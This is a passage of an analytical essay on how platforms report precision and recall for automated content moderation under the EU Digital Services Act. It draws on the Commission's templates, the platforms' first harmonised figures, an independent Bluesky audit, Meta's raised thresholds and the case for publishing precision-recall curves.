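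They base their next argument on two rights that the DSA has to balance and that moderation errors put at risk: freedom of expression and non-discrimination. The threshold sets that balance in practice, so a platform that publishes both figures reveals the effects of a choice it would otherwise make in private.

The comparison with the AI Act is weak evidence, because it depends on a footnote in guidelines that influenced a different law. The argument from rights is stronger, and the European Commission's final rules are consistent with it. Wei and colleagues note that a preparatory document for the reporting templates listed only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), has separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall.

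### What the templates ask for

The regulation's annexes give no formula for any of the three measures. In the accuracy row, platforms are told to report "the accuracy of the content moderation measures taken by automated means", which is circular. The annexes come closest to definitions in a list of indicators that platforms may describe in a free-text field. Its entries include "sensitivity, recall, hit rate, or true positive rate" and "precision or positive predictive value". These are standard synonyms, so a statistician would know which ratios the Commission means but would not know which posts to count when calculating them.

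The annexes call for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", which makes recall especially hard to interpret. Recall depends on the harmful posts a system missed, which are not among those it removed, so taken literally, the phrase would make recall 100% for every platform. To get a meaningful figure, a platform has to include other posts, and the regulation doesn't specify which.

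The table shows how much this choice matters. The hypothetical platform automatically removes posts that score 0.95 or higher and sends those that score at least 0.70 but less than 0.95 to reviewers, who are assumed to make no mistakes.

| What the platform counts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removals, out of all harmful posts | 71% | 40% |
| Automatic removals, out of the harmful posts that the system flagged | 71% | 50% |
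| Automatic and human removals, out of all harmful posts | 83% | 80% |
| Automatic removals, out of the harmful posts removed automatically | 71% | 100% |

Readers could tell these figures apart if platforms filled in the rest of the templates carefully. Platforms must report separately on each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and explain each indicator in a column for context. They must also describe how they calculated the indicators and what parameters they set for their automated systems. These parameters include thresholds, but the description only has to be qualitative, so a platform can comply without giving a number. The templates also have no row for a sample size or a confidence interval.

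### The first harmonised figures

The first reports to use the templates cover July to December 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected them for eight of the largest social media platforms. The middle columns of the table below show the overall figures the platforms reported, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The last column is calculated from those figures, because accuracy, precision and recall together reveal how much of the test set was harmful. For each harmful post, a system makes on average (1 − recall) misses and recall × (1 − precision) / precision false positives. All errors together make up (1 − accuracy) of the test set, so:

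Harmful share of test set = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | impossible |
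| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same set of posts. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy has to be at least 89.6%, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged the results of several systems or measured the three figures on different samples. If other platforms did the same, the shares calculated from their figures are only rough estimates.

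The shares are rough estimates, but they differ so much that ranking the platforms by recall would be meaningless. X appears to have measured its systems on a set in which three-quarters of the posts were harmful. TikTok's set seems to have contained hardly any harmless posts, perhaps because it consisted of posts the system had already flagged. Both recall and precision look better on such a set than they would on the whole platform. X's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision at the invented platform's 0.3% prevalence would be about 33% instead of 99.8%.

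Recall of 52% for Facebook and 98.65% for X doesn't show which platform has the better classifier, because Facebook's figures imply a far more realistic sample. If regulators or newspapers criticised platforms simply for low recall, they would give them a reason to test on easier samples.

YouTube's systems caught 15 of every 10,000 harmful user posts, a recall of 0.15%. A system that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy to two decimal places, 98.92%. Recall may be so low because YouTube counted a post as caught only if software removed it without human involvement, and sends nearly everything else to reviewers. If so, the figure would reflect a very strict threshold for automatic removal and would be a poor measure of how much harmful content YouTube finds. Recall for ads was 99.96%, but the implied share of harmful content in the ad test set was more than 50 times as high as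 in the user content test set.

The platforms also define harm differently, so a post that counts as a true positive on one may be a false positive on another. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports the Commission's finding that platforms were applying their own rules, not responding to reports of illegal content, in 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025.

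#### Missing languages and conflicting records

The breakdown by language is incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven and LinkedIn covered 22, although the study is inconsistent about whether LinkedIn's figures were by language or by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content. Figures by country are a poor substitute because a national average can hide a classifier's poor performance in a minority language.

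Platforms also have to send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, so researchers can check some of the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with 630 million of these records. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their records as fully automated. YouTube reported taking almost 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained about 170,000. When a platform's report and its database records differ on how many decisions it made or which were automated, it is hard to know which decisions its precision and recall figures cover.

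According to Commission figures reported by Agence Europe, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested over two years. The error rate across all decisions can't be inferred from that share, which is pushed up because people are more likely to appeal when they think a platform has made a mistake. Many people whose posts were wrongly removed never appeal, so the nearly 50 million reversals don't include every mistake.

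### An outside audit of Bluesky

On most platforms, outsiders can't check the reported figures because they can't see which posts the company acted on. Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, publishes every label its moderation service applies. Labels such as "porn" or "rude" determine whether the app hides a post, covers it with a warning or shows it normally, and users can change most of these settings. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used these records to measure precision and recall independently.

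To measure precision, the researchers drew 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled in 2025, about 111 for each of nine labels. Two of them judged whether each post was unsafe under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 83.7% of the posts unsafe. The table shows the results by label and the number of labelled posts in their full dataset.

| Label | Labelled posts | Precision |
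|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7,360,828 | 100% |
| Sexual | 2,243,593 | 85.6% |
| Nudity | 271,246 | 93.7% |
| Rude | 219,712 | 50.9% |
| Sexual art | 134,942 | 95.5% |
| Graphic media | 93,788 | 80.2% |
| Intolerant | 38,021 | 66.7% |
| Threat | 11,640 | 89.2% |
| Self-harm | 10,187 | 91.9% |

The overall precision of 83.7% gives each label about the same weight, so it describes how well the service does on a typical type of harm. But Bluesky used "porn" more than 700 times as often as "self-harm". Weighting each label by its number of posts raises precision to about 95%, which estimates the share of all labelled posts that are unsafe. Neither figure shows whether Bluesky chose the right label, since the researchers counted a label as correct if the post was unsafe for any reason.

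To measure recall, Singh and colleagues judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 unsafe ones. Bluesky had labelled six of them, for a recall of 22.2%. With so few unsafe posts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 11% to 41%. Bluesky labelled six of the ten posts with harms that it handles mostly by software, such as porn, and none of the 17 with harms that it leaves mainly to human moderators, such as rudeness and threats.

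A rough check suggests that the true recall may be higher than 22%. Recall equals precision times the share of posts flagged, divided by prevalence. Bluesky labelled about 1% of the 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected between March and December 2025. With the weighted precision of 95% and a prevalence of 2.7%, recall would be about 37%, and uncertainty about prevalence alone widens that to between 25% and 53%. Bluesky therefore probably misses a large share of unsafe posts, but neither this check nor the audit's own sample gives a precise estimate of that share.

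Another limitation is that the researchers annotated the posts themselves. They agreed well with each other (kappa 0.80), but people who have worked together on a study may share a view of what counts as unsafe that Bluesky's moderators don't hold. They also judged replies without seeing the conversation. They agreed with Bluesky's labels on 90.9% of original posts but only 71.5% of replies, and 97% of the posts labelled "rude" in the sample were replies. Some of the apparent false positives may therefore be correct decisions by moderators who knew the context.

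Much of the content the audit counts as unsafe, such as nudity, is allowed on Bluesky with a label. Bluesky's recall for rude posts is low partly because it chose to have people review mainly what users report. It labelled porn after a median of 5.5 seconds and rude posts after 8.4 days. The audit's 22.2% therefore can't be compared with Facebook's 52% or X's 98.65%, but it does show how different the result can be when someone outside the company draws a random sample.

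### Bluesky's published thresholds

Bluesky is one of the few platforms whose numerical thresholds are public. It sends images to Hive, a commercial service that scores them on 128 classes, such as sexual activity or blood. A program called Automod, whose code Bluesky published in April 2024, then turns some of the scores into labels. A score of at least 0.90 for sexual activity triggers the "porn" label, and a score of at least 0.96 for self-harm triggers "self-harm". The rules for underwear require 0.98.

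Singh and colleagues could not confirm that Bluesky still uses exactly these rules. But when they ran Automod on 336 images that Bluesky had labelled, it flagged 311 (92.6%), so the published rules are at least close to those in use.

They then used the rules to investigate why Bluesky misses harmful images. For each of the 336 images, they found the most similar image post without a label. Automod flagged 47 of these posts, and the annotators judged 36 of the remaining 289 unsafe. In 22 of the 36, a score that Automod uses was at least 0.55 but below its threshold. In the other 14, none of those scores was close to its threshold, but Hive gave a high score to a class that Automod ignores, such as "general suggestive".

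Lowering a threshold could catch some of the 22 images, while the other 14 would need a new rule. Without the published code, an outsider would have known only that 36 images were missed.

The 22 images that Singh and colleagues call "close threshold misses" fell short by a median of 0.28 for sexual intent and 0.21 for self-harm, so many were not very close. Lowering the self-harm threshold from 0.96 to 0.75 would catch more harmful images, but it would probably also flag more harmless ones, such as the body art and film stills that annotators found among existing false positives. The study did not measure how many. Judging whether Bluesky's thresholds are too strict would require a precision-recall curve for each class, drawn from a random sample of images.

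### What Meta has disclosed since raising its thresholds

Meta has disclosed that it raised its thresholds but has not given the numbers. It announced the change in January 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company would also more often require several reviewers to reach a decision before removing a post.

When Meta raised its thresholds, it also turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes until it could improve them, and gave other classifiers additional signals. Because it made these changes together, nobody outside the company can tell how much the higher thresholds contributed to the halving of mistakes it reported for the United States.

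Meta's later reports include precision. Its estimate that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. This looks like a modest improvement, although Meta left large spam attacks out of the 2024 estimate and may have treated them differently in the later figures.

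Meta's DSA reports for the second half of 2025 give higher figures, 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the DSA figures cover automated moderation while Meta's own reports cover all removals worldwide. For Facebook, the DSA figure implies that 1 removal in 25 is wrong, and the figure in Meta's own reports implies about 1 in 11.

Social Media Today called Meta's emphasis on fewer mistakes misleading, because the company was also acting on less terrorist and hateful content. Higher precision could come from better classifiers or from stricter thresholds that miss more harmful content.

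Meta answers that prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, has stayed about the same for most types of harm. This is relevant evidence because a large fall in recall should eventually expose people to more harmful content. But the measure also depends on how Meta labels its samples. In the last quarter of 2025, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. If a change in labelling can raise the estimate by about half, it could also hide a real change of that size. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence, which may make comparisons with earlier years even harder.

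Some changes are easier to interpret. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in the same quarter, which Meta attributes to adjustments to its detection technology. A bug also more than doubled the number of false positives for a brief period, although Meta announced no change of threshold.

Recall figures from before and after January 2025 would show much more directly what Meta gave up for higher precision. Wei and colleagues suspect that large companies already calculate recall internally by comparing the number of removals with an estimate of all violations. Outsiders can't do this with Meta's published figures, because Meta reports prevalence in views and removals in posts. The DSA figures of 52% and 73% are a start, but they cover the second half of 2025, after the change.

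### Whether platforms should publish whole curves

One pair of precision and recall figures describes a classifier at a single threshold. If a platform reports 95% precision and 40% recall, a regulator can't tell whether it could have caught half of all harmful posts with slightly more mistakes or only by removing huge numbers of harmless ones. A precision-recall curve would show which is true. It would also show whether a change in the published figures came from a new threshold, which moves the platform to another point on the same curve, or from a better classifier, which changes the curve itself. For example, comparing curves from before and after January 2025 would separate the effect of Meta's higher thresholds from that of its improved classifiers.

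The strongest objection to publishing numerical thresholds is that it could help people evade detection. On most platforms, a threshold alone would help them little, because users can't see the scores of their own posts. Bluesky is an exception, because a developer can buy access to Hive, score an image privately, and alter it until its score for sexual activity falls below 0.90. The audit reproduced 92.6% of Bluesky's labels, which suggests that this would often work.

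Publishing a precision-recall curve without its thresholds is less risky than publishing both, because the curve alone doesn't show how a particular post will score. Separate curves for each language and harm could still reveal where detection is weakest. Someone who wanted to spread threats might choose a language in which the platform catches only a tenth of them. But users of that language most need to know about the gap, and determined abusers can discover it by posting.

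The cost of labelling is a more practical objection. Wei and colleagues treat it as a legal limit, because an excessive reporting duty would interfere with a company's freedom to conduct a business. Their stratified sampling method reduces the cost, and they expect Reddit could afford to report recall for more of its forums every year.

Estimating recall from random samples would cost a large platform little. If it labelled 20,000 random posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, with three reviewers per post, it would need 1.44 million judgements. At 100 judgements an hour, these would take 14,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for seven full-time reviewers. At the $20 an hour that the 2026 audit of Twitter assumed for English, each report would cost about $290,000. If 0.3% of posts were harmful, each language's sample would contain about 60 harmful posts, enough for a rough estimate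 of recall but too few to divide by type of harm. The work would burden a much smaller company, but the DSA already exempts micro and small enterprises from the reporting duty unless they run a very large platform.

Once a platform has scored and labelled a random sample, it can calculate precision and recall at every threshold from the same labels. Cost is therefore a better argument against measuring recall in great detail than against publishing a precision-recall curve.

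Companies may also object that their classifiers are trade secrets. A precision-recall curve shows how well a classifier works on one platform's posts, but not how the company built it or what data it used. Competitors would learn something about the classifier's weaknesses, and a vendor such as Hive might lose customers if its curve looked poor. However, the DSA already makes platforms publish points on this curve, and competitors can draw some of the same conclusions from those.

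As a compromise, platforms could publish curves for broad types of harm and give the thresholds and detailed results only to regulators and approved researchers. Trujillo and colleagues note that researcher access under the DSA has faced substantial barriers, so this would work only if access improved.

They also propose that software check every report before publication. The software could catch missing languages and, with one more rule, impossible combinations such as Snapchat's. It could not detect that a platform had tested its classifier on an unusually easy sample, which would make a curve as misleading as a single pair of figures. To detect that, a regulator would need its own random sample of posts, the platform's scores for them, and people outside the company to label them.
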